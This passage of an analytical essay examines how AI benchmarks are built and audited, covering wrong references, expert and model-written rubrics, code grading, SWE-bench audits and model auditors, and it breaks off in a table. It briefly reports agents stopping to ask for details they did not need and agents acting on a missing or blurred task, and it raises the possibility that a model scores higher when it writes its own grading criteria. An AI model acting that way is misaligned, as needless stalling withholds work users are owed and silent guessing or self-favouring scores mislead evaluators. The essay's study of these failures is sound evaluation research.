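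Wrong references leave a benchmark's ranking of models unchanged only if all the models respond to them in the same way. Some argue that these errors don't matter because the benchmark only compares models with one another and every model is affected equally, which assumes that this condition holds. Suppose two of a test's ten references are wrong. Model A answers those two questions correctly and loses both marks, while model B makes the same mistakes as the references and gains both.

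| | Correct on the 8 sound items | On the 2 faulty items | Truly correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | Right twice, marked wrong | 8 | 6 |
| Model B | 7 | Wrong twice, marked right | 7 | 9 |

Model A is better, but B wins by three marks. More generally, let e be the share of items with a wrong reference. On those items, let c be the rate at which a model is right and m the rate at which it repeats the reference's mistake. Its score then changes by

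e × (m − c).

The change is −20 percentage points for A and +20 for B. A ranking is safe when the change is the same for both models, or when the true gap between them is larger than the difference between their changes.

On ERI's five-point scale, a faulty reference could at worst push one model from 5 to 1 and another from 1 to 5, changing the gap between them by eight points on that item. Faults in 2% of items could not alone produce GPT-5's lead of 0.17. But Mistral 7B finished only 0.06 ahead of Llama 3.3 70B, which has ten times as many parameters, and faults in fewer than 1% of items could reverse that result. These are worst-case limits, because real errors would partly cancel out.

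Naser and colleagues also say that the generator, the candidates and the graders "share no training pipeline". No model does two of these jobs, but OpenAI made the generator, the winning candidate and one of the graders, and Anthropic and Mistral each supplied both a candidate and a grader. Averaging graders from three companies dilutes any one company's bias, and the ranking was the same with each grader. This is useful evidence about the graders but little about the references, since all three graders marked answers against references that GPT-5 Mini had written.

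Another reply relies on agreement among the candidates. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 all scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the items, and Naser and colleagues reason that at least one of them would have departed from a wrong reference. Yet models trained on many of the same textbooks and websites can share a misconception. They also cite the small spread of scores on most items, with an average standard deviation of 0.74. This is even weaker evidence, because the spread is small whether the candidates all repeat the reference's mistake and score well or all avoid it and score badly. A fault increases the spread only when it divides the candidates.

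The last reply is an estimate of how common the errors are. The three strongest candidates scored 3 or less on only 1.7% of items, which Naser and colleagues treat as an upper bound on the share of invented references. They reason that strong models would answer such items correctly and lose marks for contradicting the reference. But the count leaves out mistakes that the strong models share and mistakes that the graders penalize only lightly, and it may include sound questions that are simply hard. The 1.7% is therefore a rough estimate, and the true rate could be higher.

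Either of two checks would give a firmer estimate of how many references are wrong. The builders could add errors to 100 references and count how many the method flags. If it flagged only half, the real number of faults might be about twice the number it detects. Alternatively, experts could check 300 randomly chosen references. If they found no errors, the builders could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all references were wrong.

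### Criteria from experts alone

The argument for giving models less of the work is that a benchmark is most useful on tasks where models still fail, and those are the tasks where a model is least able to identify what a good answer must contain. Its draft rubric may look thorough but omit the criterion that separates sound work from plausible work, and an expert who edits the draft may then miss the omission too.

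*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) banned language models from every stage of annotation. Its 38 annotators had advanced degrees or equivalent experience in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Each wrote tasks they might give a junior colleague, which called for a report of several pages. For each task they wrote about 15 to 60 criteria, justified each one, and used them to mark answers from three models. Reviewers had to approve each stage before the next began. A task took its author 10 to 20 hours, so the 80 tasks took 800 to 1,600 hours, not counting the reviewers' time.

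Experts applied the resulting criteria consistently. When other experts re-marked 1,127 of the same answer-and-criterion pairs, agreement was 0.912 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. This means the score depends little on who is grading, but it doesn't show that the criteria reward the right things.

Wang and colleagues contrast this with DeepResearch-Bench, an earlier benchmark of research reports, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference output. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored over 97% of the available marks, far ahead of every other model. It might have won anyway, but the score doesn't show how much of its lead came from matching criteria and a reference it had written itself.

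Rubrics written by experts can still have faults, however. ProfBench's reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some point. OfficeTown's experts recommended only about one change for every eight model-written criteria, although the two groups may have applied very different standards. Tkachenko and colleagues later left ProfBench's chemistry tasks out of their experiments because they found vague or hedged criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision. A model could have flagged many such faults without writing any criteria, which is an argument for letting models advise.

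ProfBench also uses a model for routine grading, at a cost of about $12 for a run with OpenAI's o3, and tests its graders against experts' verdicts. Having experts do all the grading would be better in principle, but few benchmark builders could afford it. At GDPval's cost of $86 per expert-graded deliverable, grading ten models on 100 tasks would cost $86,000.

### Verdicts from code

Code is the cheaper way to take models out of grading. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses code to grade most of its 1,490 tasks, which come from 55 fields, including machining, finance and radiology. Experts submit projects that took them days or weeks, along with the finished work. AI tools help them complete the description, files and scoring plan, so models still have an advisory role. Engineers then turn the plan into a program, and a committee of experts checks that the reference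 is correct and that the scoring is neither too strict nor too lenient.

Most of the programs begin with a pass-or-fail condition and score quality only if the answer passes. In a machining task, the program simulates the cutting tool's path and gives zero if the tool would collide with anything. Otherwise, it compares 10,000 points on the finished surface with a reference part and awards credit according to how many lie within set distances. In an injection-moulding task, most of the marks depend on whether each reported figure is within 1% of the reference simulation's value.

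A program gives the same answer the same grade every time, and it isn't related to any of the models being graded. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on video-game projects, provides good evidence that grading by program can also be accurate. Its verdicts depend entirely on whether the project builds and passes a hidden set of tests. Regrading all 1,210 submissions gave identical verdicts, and two experts who independently reviewed 195 of the submissions agreed with every verdict.

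Tests can also miss a great deal. All 115 patches that Shi and colleagues studied had passed the test that originally exposed the bug, yet the developers judged 71 of them invalid. Some hid the symptom without fixing the cause. The difference probably lies in the tests. *GameEngineBench* used tests that were written for grading and revised after studying failures in trial runs, whereas each Google patch only had to stop one known failure. Good tests need expert work too, and a program that checks answers against a reference can be no more accurate than that reference. On the lease question, it would reject the defensible answer of $8,030 every time.

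The need for checkable results also affects which tasks a benchmark includes. Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because no program could determine whether the design is good. They accept a task to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the maps, characters and events. Reproducing a game is easier to score but doesn't test invention. For office software, *AutomationBench* (2026) similarly checks whether the right emails and records exist when the agent has finished, and gives no partial credit. That suits an automated workflow, where a half-finished job may be useless, but it would be a poor way to grade a letter to an angry customer, which could be factually correct and still have a badly misjudged tone.

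Explanations, legal arguments and design proposals are hard to grade with code because many different answers can be good, and their quality depends on meaning. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a shift from "brittle scripts" towards rubrics as tasks become more open-ended, and argues that practitioners should write the rubrics. Even Agents' Last Exam uses model graders for a minority of its work, mainly images, video and written reports. It asks them narrow yes-or-no questions and adds up the answers with code. It rejects any task whose only proposed test is to ask a model whether the result looks right.

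Much professional work can be checked partly by a program and partly by a person or a model. In the illustrative lease rubric, a program could check the expense of $7,875 and the accrual of $4,875, which are worth eight of the ten points, leaving only the explanation of the exemption for a person or a model to read. This works less well for a consulting memo, where the figures may be the least important part.

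### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about money and about what a benchmark should measure. The rest turns on questions that experiments can answer:

- **Can models tell when a task is unclear?** Experts gain from a model's advice only if it finds real gaps without raising too many false alarms. Letting models write the tasks demands more, because a model that cannot see a gap in someone else's task will probably leave gaps in its own.
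- **Do a model's changes to a rubric bring grades closer to expert judgement?** If they do, and experts notice what a draft leaves out, drafting by models saves expensive time. If experts mostly correct what is on the page, they should write the criteria first.
- **Does a reference output have to come from a person?** An expert may be able to correct a model's answer until it is as good as one written from scratch. The case for generated benchmarks is much weaker if the model's mistakes tend to survive that check.
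- **How much does a model gain when it or a close relative writes the standard or gives the grades?** A small and even effect would leave most rankings intact. A large one would justify much of the cost of expert criteria and purpose-built tests.
- **Can builders measure a model grader's errors on a sample and correct for them?** If the errors are stable across candidates, a cheap grader with known faults may be good enough. If they change from one candidate to the next, code and expert verdicts are worth more.

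## Can a model tell whether a task is clear?

SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair, offers the best evidence on this question because people have rechecked its tasks several times. Each task gives the model the code of an open-source project and a report of a problem with it. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check the change. Those tests come from the developers' fix, so they can depend on details missing from the report.

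OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how professional developers screened SWE-bench tasks in 2024 for clear descriptions and fair tests. Three developers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

### What three reviewers per task missed

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, covering the 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the problems had material faults:

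- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow. They enforced one way of writing the fix and rejected others that worked.
- 18.8% had tests that were too wide. They checked for functions that the description did not ask for.
- 5.1% had other faults.

In a narrow case from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In a wide case from sympy, a mathematics library, the original change fixed three problems, but the description covers only one.

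OpenAI chose these 138 problems because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the roughly 82 faulty problems are already 16% of the benchmark's 500. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that careful people leave such gaps because someone who knows one solution comes to think its details are obvious. That would explain task authors' omissions better than reviewers', although a reviewer who reads the official fix before judging the description may make the same mistake.

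### Models in the SWE-bench Pro audit

OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Models did much of the auditing this time. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews.

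In one review, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, opened each project's code, ran tests and studied how models had failed. They did this several times, then a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI puts the overall figure at about 30%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives a simple example, in which the description specified one space and the hidden test required two.

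The engineers upheld 87% of the filter's flags, which is a good result for a first screen. They formed their own view before they could look at the filter's analysis, but could change it afterwards. They also found more kinds of fault than the agents did. In 9.4% of the benchmark, they identified the main problem as tests that let incomplete fixes pass, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

The audit can't show how many faults the filter missed, because neither review covered the other 445 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimated that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's "broken" category is broader, because it also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

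### Testing models on known faults

Measuring how many faults a model misses requires tasks whose faults are already known. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, assembled 112 tasks that earlier human audits had found too strict and 94 that looked sound. For each of the 94, all three of OpenAI's original reviewers had approved the tests, and at least 90% of the top 30 coding agents had solved the task, with differing fixes. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, received only each task's description and tests. Each model had to list everything the tests required and decide which requirements the description settled. For each requirement the description left open, the model had to describe a reasonable fix that would fail the tests.

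| | Too-strict tasks found, of 112 | Sound tasks flagged, of 94 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 105 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 4 |
| Flagged by both | 100 | 4 |

These results are strong, and they did not depend on GPT, since requiring it to agree with Claude changed neither of Claude's totals. But the test cases were unusually clear, and Aggarwal and Hu did not measure accuracy on borderline tasks. The two models found 97% of the faults in tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had unanimously rejected, but 78% of those in tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where longer descriptions specify more of what the tests check.

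Aggarwal and Hu then had the models read both benchmarks in full. The models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. To check the flags on Verified, Claude loosened the requirements that the task descriptions had left open, and Aggarwal and Hu regraded 2,186 failed fixes from the top 30 agents. Of these, 61% passed.

Some of those fixes may be wrong, because looser tests also pass more incorrect fixes. When Aggarwal and Hu forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the fixes that had previously failed now passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the fixes they inspected had repaired the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the correct work that the tests had rejected.

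### How a model auditor works

Builders of other kinds of benchmark need a check that doesn't depend on code tests. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built one called Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA) and ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It works in four steps:

1. A collecting agent downloads the benchmark and writes a program that puts every task into the same form. The resulting record holds the instruction and the reference answer, and points to the scoring code and any attached files.
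2. An auditing agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in the main runs, opens those files. In "static" mode it sees only the task materials. In "trajectory" mode it also reads records of models attempting the task.
3. The auditor looks for faults in three categories. An instruction fault is missing, ambiguous or misleading information. An environment fault is a conflict between the instruction and the files or tools provided. An evaluation fault is a wrong reference answer, or scoring that is too strict, too loose or aimed at something else.
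4. For each fault, the auditor cites the file that shows it, rates its severity and suggests a repair.

The auditor's main question is "could a competent developer, reading only the prompt, reliably produce a passing solution?" It has to imagine giving the prompt to five such developers who can't see the tests. The task is faulty if most of them would fail because they understood the request differently, but not if they would understand it and find the work hard. A vague prompt is also acceptable if anyone in the field would know the usual approach.

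A task from Terminal-Bench 2 fails this test. It requires running an old version of Windows in an emulator that accepts keyboard input from a program. The emulator can accept this input in several ways, but the scoring code only checks for a connection at one file path. The prompt doesn't include that path, and a skilled administrator would have no reason to choose it.

ABA found a major fault in 25.7% of all tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. Wang and colleagues checked these findings in several ways. In the table, a finding is a strict match if it identifies the same underlying fault as the human source. The figures in brackets also count near matches.

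| Check | Known faults that ABA found | ABA findings that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 faults that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers fixed | 67% (81%) | 58% (71%) |
| 24 faults that experts fixed in BIXBench | 63% (79%) | 50% (71%) |
| 56 major findings from 12 benchmarks | – | 73% (91%) |
| 30 minor findings from the same benchmarks | – | 63% (83%) |
| 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified, trajectory mode | – | 92% (96%) |

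The maintainers' fixes are the best test of what ABA misses, because the maintainers made them without seeing ABA's output. The 58% in that row is probably too low, since ABA may have found real faults that the maintainers had not fixed. The last three rows rely on reviewers who saw each finding before judging it, and a well-argued finding can persuade them. Still, a reviewer rejected one finding that sounds convincing, which objected that the only accepted link for a model's source was a stranger's personal copy of the code, when the task had asked for official sources.

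An audit costs about $0.60 per task. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reports that human annotation for this kind of task costs about $100 for a little over an hour's work. At those prices, a builder could run ABA on every draft and spend most of the budget on paying people to check what it found.

Different audits of the same benchmark also give quite different totals. The figures for ABA come from its static mode.

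| Share of tasks with a fault | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| ABA, major faults only | 4% | 12% |
| ABA, major and minor faults | 11% | 31% |
| Aggarwal and Hu's two models | 23% | 35% |
| OpenAI's engineers | at least 16% | 34% |

ABA flagged 57 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's engineers had found about 82 faulty tasks among just 138, so ABA missed at least 25 or so, even if all its flags were right. Aggarwal and Hu's figure is higher, which could be because they used a newer model or because they asked about one kind of fault.

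### Sorting faults from false alarms

Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, a simpler auditor than ABA. It puts the instruction, reference program, scoring script and environment description into a single request and asks a model to compare them. The model must merge findings that one repair would fix and split those that need separate repairs. It must also drop findings about details that a candidate could discover by looking at the files, and give each remaining finding a confidence score.

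Tu and colleagues first ran BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine outside experts had helped to check. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 faults. In one, the instruction named one data file and the reference program read another. BenchGuard had helped to find those 12 faults, so its high score on them gives little indication of what it misses.

BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, is a better test. Independent experts had re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues, 21 of which were missing or ambiguous details in the question. Five models then audited all 50 tasks.

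| Auditor model | Findings | Expert issues matched exactly, of 24 | Matched at least in part | Findings per exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 9 | 14 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 8 | 14 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 | 13 | 19 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 102 | 12 | 21 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 114 | 11 | 23 | 10.4 |
| All five together | 383 | 20 | 23 | 19.2 |

No single model exactly matched much more than half of the 24 issues. Running all five models costs less than $15 and finds 20 of them, but someone then has to read 383 findings. Adding the other four models to Claude Opus 4.6 gives seven more exact matches and 317 more findings, or about 45 findings to read for each extra issue. A builder could instead keep only the issues that at least three models found, but that would leave 11.

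The number of findings is also a poor guide to which tasks need work. The published rates work out to an average of 1.9 findings per model on a task that the experts had revised and 1.3 on one they had left alone. A reviewer therefore learns little from the existence of a finding and has to read it.

Tu and colleagues did this for the 272 findings that matched none of the experts' issues, even in part:

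- 112 criticised the scoring without showing that any grade would change.
- 48 disputed a scientific choice that was defensible.
- 44 asked for information that the test environment already supplied.
- 44 were reasonable requests for clarity that did not affect the score.
- 24 described contradictions that would change the answer. Several models had reported the same ones, so these came down to five probable faults.

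The models found five probable faults that expert review had left in place, a good return on $15. In one task, the question asks about all significantly affected genes, but the reference program silently drops two samples before counting the genes. All five models flagged this. In another task, the scoring code removes a minus sign.

The sorting took less than an hour, or about 13 seconds per finding. Other builders may be slower. Tu and colleagues had designed the categories and knew the tool, and an outsider would need longer to decide whether a disputed scientific choice is defensible. A benchmark of 1,000 similar tasks would produce about 7,700 findings from the five models. Reading them would take 28 hours at 13 seconds each, or 255 hours at two minutes each.

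### Why rare faults make false alarms common

The share of flagged tasks that are actually faulty depends on how common faults are, as well as on the checker. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* used 300 Python tasks from SWE-bench's original screening on which all the human reviewers had agreed, and only 18 of them were unclear. It compared several ways of using one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to find those 18. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

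| How the model checked the task | Unclear tasks found, of 18 | Clear tasks flagged, of 282 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a direct question | 10 | 16 |
| Explored the project's code with Claude Code | 10 | 14 |
| Followed a fixed checklist (SPICE) | 18 | 81 |
| Used lessons from past human verdicts (ExLabel) | 11 | 7 |

The checklist flags every unclear task, but more than four in five of its alarms are false. ExLabel, the study's proposed method, first judges tasks that people have already labelled, compares its verdicts with theirs, and records general lessons to use on similar tasks. This cut false alarms by more than half compared with the direct question. ExLabel did much worse in seven other programming languages, where it found 9 of 26 unclear tasks and raised 32 false alarms.

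Let p be the share of tasks that are unclear, h the share of those that the checker flags, and f the share of clear tasks that it flags by mistake. The proportion of alarms that are real is

p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

With the direct question, the model flags 10 of the 18 unclear tasks and 16 of the 282 clear ones. Only 6% of the tasks in this sample are unclear, so just 38% of the flags are correct. If 30% were unclear, as might be true of first drafts, 81% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates. A clarity check is therefore most useful early, before people have removed the obvious faults. Later, most flags may be false, and a reviewer may be right to dismiss them.

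Counting flagged tasks can also mislead, because an auditor may flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study, *Task Verification Bench*, in which counting such flags as correct overstated the share of faults found by up to 54 percentage points.

### Gaps that a model fills from its own knowledge

A model with extensive knowledge of a subject may fail to detect that a task is incomplete. OpenAI found that one task in SWE-bench Verified has tests that require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2 supplied it, and its reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. GPT-5.2 was attempting these tasks rather than checking them, but a model checking a task could recall a missing detail in the same way and overlook its absence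 from the description. A model's success on a task is therefore weak evidence that the task is clear.

Models also guess when they have nothing to remember. In *AM-Bench* (2026), researchers removed or blurred a constraint in the tasks they gave to agents. The agents finished almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that respected the constraint fell by 73 percentage points. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the whole task with "xxxx". In some responses, the model acknowledged that the task was missing and then acted anyway.

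These experiments tested how models carry out tasks, which is a different skill from reviewing them. Users often want a sensible guess, and a model can guess and still identify its answer as a guess. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), three models followed building instructions with some details left out. When the speaker expected listeners to use the context, the models chose the plausible reading in 89 to 98% of cases, but gave lower ratings of their own certainty than when the instructions were complete. So a model may have information about missing details that doesn't appear in its answer, and a benchmark builder has to ask for it.

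Whether a model notices that a task is unclear depends partly on how it is asked. If the request is "Is this task clear?", the model may find one sensible reading and stop. Aggarwal and Hu's full prompt has the model look for a second reading by describing reasonable work that would fail. On their 138 development tasks, replacing this prompt with a single paragraph cut the share of too-strict tasks found from 81% to 72%, while rerunning the full prompt changed that share by only about one point. For the lease question, a checker that knows IFRS 16 might apply the exemption and report no problem. It would be more likely to find the $8,030 if the builder asked it for another figure that a competent accountant could defend.

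### Detail that a professional would not need

A model can also make the opposite mistake and ask for something that the intended reader already has or can work out. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to hold back, reports both mistakes. The agents went ahead with instructions such as "finalize", which could mean save or send. But in a task that gave the order number in full, Claude Opus stopped to ask for a customer account number it did not need.

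ABA's results on GDPval suggest that this problem may be widespread in professional work. In a 220-task version of the benchmark, the auditor flagged major faults in 80 tasks, minor ones in 95, and none in the other 45. That leaves about 20% of tasks without faults, far below the 89% that GDPval's human graders called well specified, although ABA also counts faults in files and scoring. Still, a major fault is supposed to make a task almost impossible to understand without further information, and it is hard to believe that more than a third of the tasks are that unclear when each passed several reviews by people in the occupation. Even if only 73% of the major findings were real, as in ABA's general sample, about 27% of the tasks would have a major fault.

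Access to a project's code does not seem to be enough for a model to tell whether a task is clear. OpenAI gave its investigator agents the full code of each project so that they could check which ambiguities the surrounding code resolved. In the table above, however, GPT-5.6 Luna found no more of the unclear tasks when it could explore the code, and it raised 14 false alarms instead of 16. Past human verdicts helped more, perhaps because they show what people in the field expect one another to know, but few new benchmarks outside software have hundreds of them.

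### Ambiguity that belongs to the skill

Some gaps in a task's instructions reflect real scientific work and should stay. One BIXBench question asked for a comparison of gene activity between patients and healthy people, but the reference program also adjusted for sex, which the question didn't mention. The experts treated this as a missing requirement and revised the question. The revision makes the scoring fair, because a candidate that left out the adjustment would otherwise lose marks for a defensible choice. But deciding what to adjust for is part of a scientist's job, and the revised question no longer tests whether a model would make the adjustment without being told.

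People can over-specify a task even without using a model. In another BIXBench question, the experts added an instruction to report a proportion as a decimal rather than a percentage, although the grader accepted both. Clarity checks make this more tempting because they produce a long list of possible additions.

Removing unclear tasks has a similar effect on the benchmark as a whole. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that SWE-bench Verified tests a biased subset of real programming because its screening selected problems with clear descriptions and definite solutions. Engineers often have to work out what the problem is. Removing every task that ABA flagged in trajectory mode raised the leading agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 11 to 13 points. Some of that rise comes from removing unfair failures, and some may come from removing tasks where working out the request was the hard part.

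A builder who confirms a gap can add the missing detail to the task or change the scoring to accept other reasonable answers. Changing the scoring leaves the decision to the candidate, but someone has to anticipate which answers are reasonable. In one case, Claude loosened a pylint test so far that it would accept any file path containing the tool's name, including wrong ones. For a task with a rubric, an expert can often list the alternatives. The lease rubric could accept $8,030 from a candidate that applies the ordinary rules and explains why, and keep separate points for noticing that the exemption was available.

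If the author left the gap on purpose, the best fix may be to explain what candidates should infer, and from what evidence, in a note that only reviewers and checking models can see. A reviewer could then challenge the author's reason for the gap, and a later model check would be less likely to report it as a mistake again.

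## Do model edits to a rubric bring grades closer to expert judgement?

Only an expert can decide whether the lease rubric should accept $8,030. Most rubric edits that models propose look more modest, such as replacing a vague word, splitting a long criterion or adding an example. The builder hopes these edits will make the model grader's verdicts match an expert's more often, but checking this takes expert time. Checking whether several model graders match one another is much easier, so builders may be tempted to do that instead.

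### Consensus and human agreement

Suppose a criterion for the lease question is "explains the use of the low-value exemption", and there are ten answers to grade. Four name the exemption and explain that it applies because telephones are cheap even when new. Four name it without a reason, and two never mention it. The expert wanted the reason and would pass only the first four. One model grader interprets the criterion as the expert does, but another passes all eight answers that name the exemption. A model then rewords the criterion so that both graders interpret it the same way.

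| Wording | Graders agree with each other | Graders agree with the expert (average) |
|---|---|---|
| "Explains the use of the exemption" | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| "States that the exemption applies" | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| "Gives the reason that the exemption applies" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Both new wordings produce perfect grader consensus, but one lowers human agreement and the other raises it. A builder who looked only at the graders could not tell which wording raised it. Rewording can also leave human agreement unchanged. If the expert would have passed two of the four answers that give no explicit reason, the strict and lenient readings would each match eight of the ten verdicts, and the average would stay at eight whichever reading the model chose.

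Real graders can agree with one another in this unhelpful way. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), three people and five model graders scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two raters' scores.

| | Two people | Two graders | A grader and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
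| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

If people and graders were all noisy judges of the same quality, with unrelated errors, each figure in the last column would be close to the geometric mean of the other two, which is 0.36 for the first two rows and 0.50 for the third. The graders fall well below this on language and hallucinations, but come much closer on task quality, which asks whether an answer meets constraints that anyone can check. Adding graders did not solve this, because averaging more of them moved the result towards what the graders had in common. The five graders include GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models may be closer to people, but their agreement with one another would not show it.

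### Rewriting the clauses that graders dispute

Disagreement between graders could still be useful as a sign of where a rubric is ambiguous. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a procedure that finds and repairs such clauses without seeing any human verdicts:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric for each quality into sub-criteria.
2. Five graders judge a development sample against every sub-criterion and give short reasons.
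3. For each sub-criterion, the procedure counts how often the ten possible pairs of graders disagree. It selects the most disputed ones, up to five for each quality and never more than half.
4. The editor rewrites each selected clause once, after seeing the answers that divided the graders and the graders' reasons. Where the sample allows, the new clause comes with examples of answers that all five graders passed or all five failed.

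The plan also included moving simple sub-criteria into code, but the editor found none of the 75 suitable for the four available programs.

Han and Kim added a control because almost any edit with examples might raise agreement. The same editor rewrote an equal number of clauses drawn at random from those the procedure had not selected. Each version had 23 rewritten clauses. Three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite graded with six versions of the rubrics, which took 129,770 requests and cost $237.

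Han and Kim used three datasets that already had human judgements. SummEval has news summaries that experts scored from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The HealthBench sample has physicians' verdicts on whether medical answers met a criterion. USR has people's ratings of replies in conversations. Before the main run, they chose nine comparisons and decided to count a change in Krippendorff's alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

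| Difference (95% interval) | SummEval | HealthBench | USR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha among graders, edited minus original | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) |
| Alpha among graders, edited minus control | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |
| Human agreement, edited minus original | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

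Human agreement here is a rank correlation for SummEval and USR. For HealthBench it is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

On SummEval, rewriting disputed clauses raised the graders' consensus from 0.577 to 0.646, as intended, while rewriting other clauses hardly changed it, so the graders really had been reading the disputed clauses differently. Their agreement with the experts did not detectably change. The results on HealthBench and USR met none of the preset criteria. Human agreement fell on HealthBench, but the fall was not significant after correction for the nine tests.

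The control also matched people slightly better than the targeted edits did on all three datasets, by 0.007 to 0.022. All three intervals include zero, so this may be chance, but the editor's inputs could plausibly explain it. The editor had information about which readings divided the graders, but not about which one the experts held. Its examples also came from cases where all five graders agreed, so a mistake they shared could enter the rubric as an example of correct grading.

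The experiment has several limits. Three of the five graders are from the same model family as the editor, and the other two are small models. On HealthBench, the editor changed only 5 of 34 criteria, which affected 15% of the test items, and it added no examples to those criteria. The SummEval interval runs from a loss of nearly 0.04 in agreement with humans to a gain of about 0.02. SummEval's rubrics describe general qualities such as coherence, while the lease rubric names a figure and leaves graders much less to interpret, so rewording it might not have the same benefits or risks.

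### Rewording with human scores in hand

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, used human judgements to guide the rewording of its criteria. It has factual criteria for each question and shared "delivery" criteria, such as tone and relevance. For every question, a researcher with over ten years' experience in the field scored one model's answer, and a second researcher checked the scores.

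The researchers then had a model grader explain each of its verdicts on random subsets of the questions. Where it had applied a delivery criterion differently from them, they used its explanation to find the misreading and changed the criterion's description. They stopped when the correlation between the model's scores and their own no longer improved. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the final correlation was 0.96 on factual criteria, 0.78 on delivery criteria and 0.85 overall.

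Meiklejohn and colleagues give the correlation for the final wording only, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also don't mention testing the final wording on a separate set of answers. If they measured the 0.78 correlation on answers that had guided the edits, the correlation on new answers is probably somewhat lower. The method still has an advantage over the SummEval procedure, because a rewording that settled on the wrong reading would have lowered the correlation the team was tracking.

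*MetaRubric* (2026), a method for training models with rubrics, adds the missing safeguard by testing each edit before accepting it. A model may rewrite one ambiguous criterion at a time, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". An answer could meet the first wording merely by noting that advice differs between regions. The method accepts the change only if it improves agreement with a reference panel by a set amount on held-out responses and a separate review confirms that the new wording keeps the original requirement. A benchmark builder could use the same rule with a panel of experts, but with a panel of models it would again reward agreement with the models' consensus.

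### Examples, separate calls and extra words

A rubric can also include human verdicts as worked examples. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used student essays and answers to written instructions that people had already scored. They kept the human raters' rubrics the same and changed only what GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B received. In one version the grader judged all the criteria in a single call, and in another it judged each criterion in a separate call. A third version used separate calls and added background information, where available, and three scored examples of high, medium and low quality. The table shows agreement with people, measured by Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order pairs of answers.

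| | One call | Separate calls | Separate calls with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, word choice in one set of essays | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
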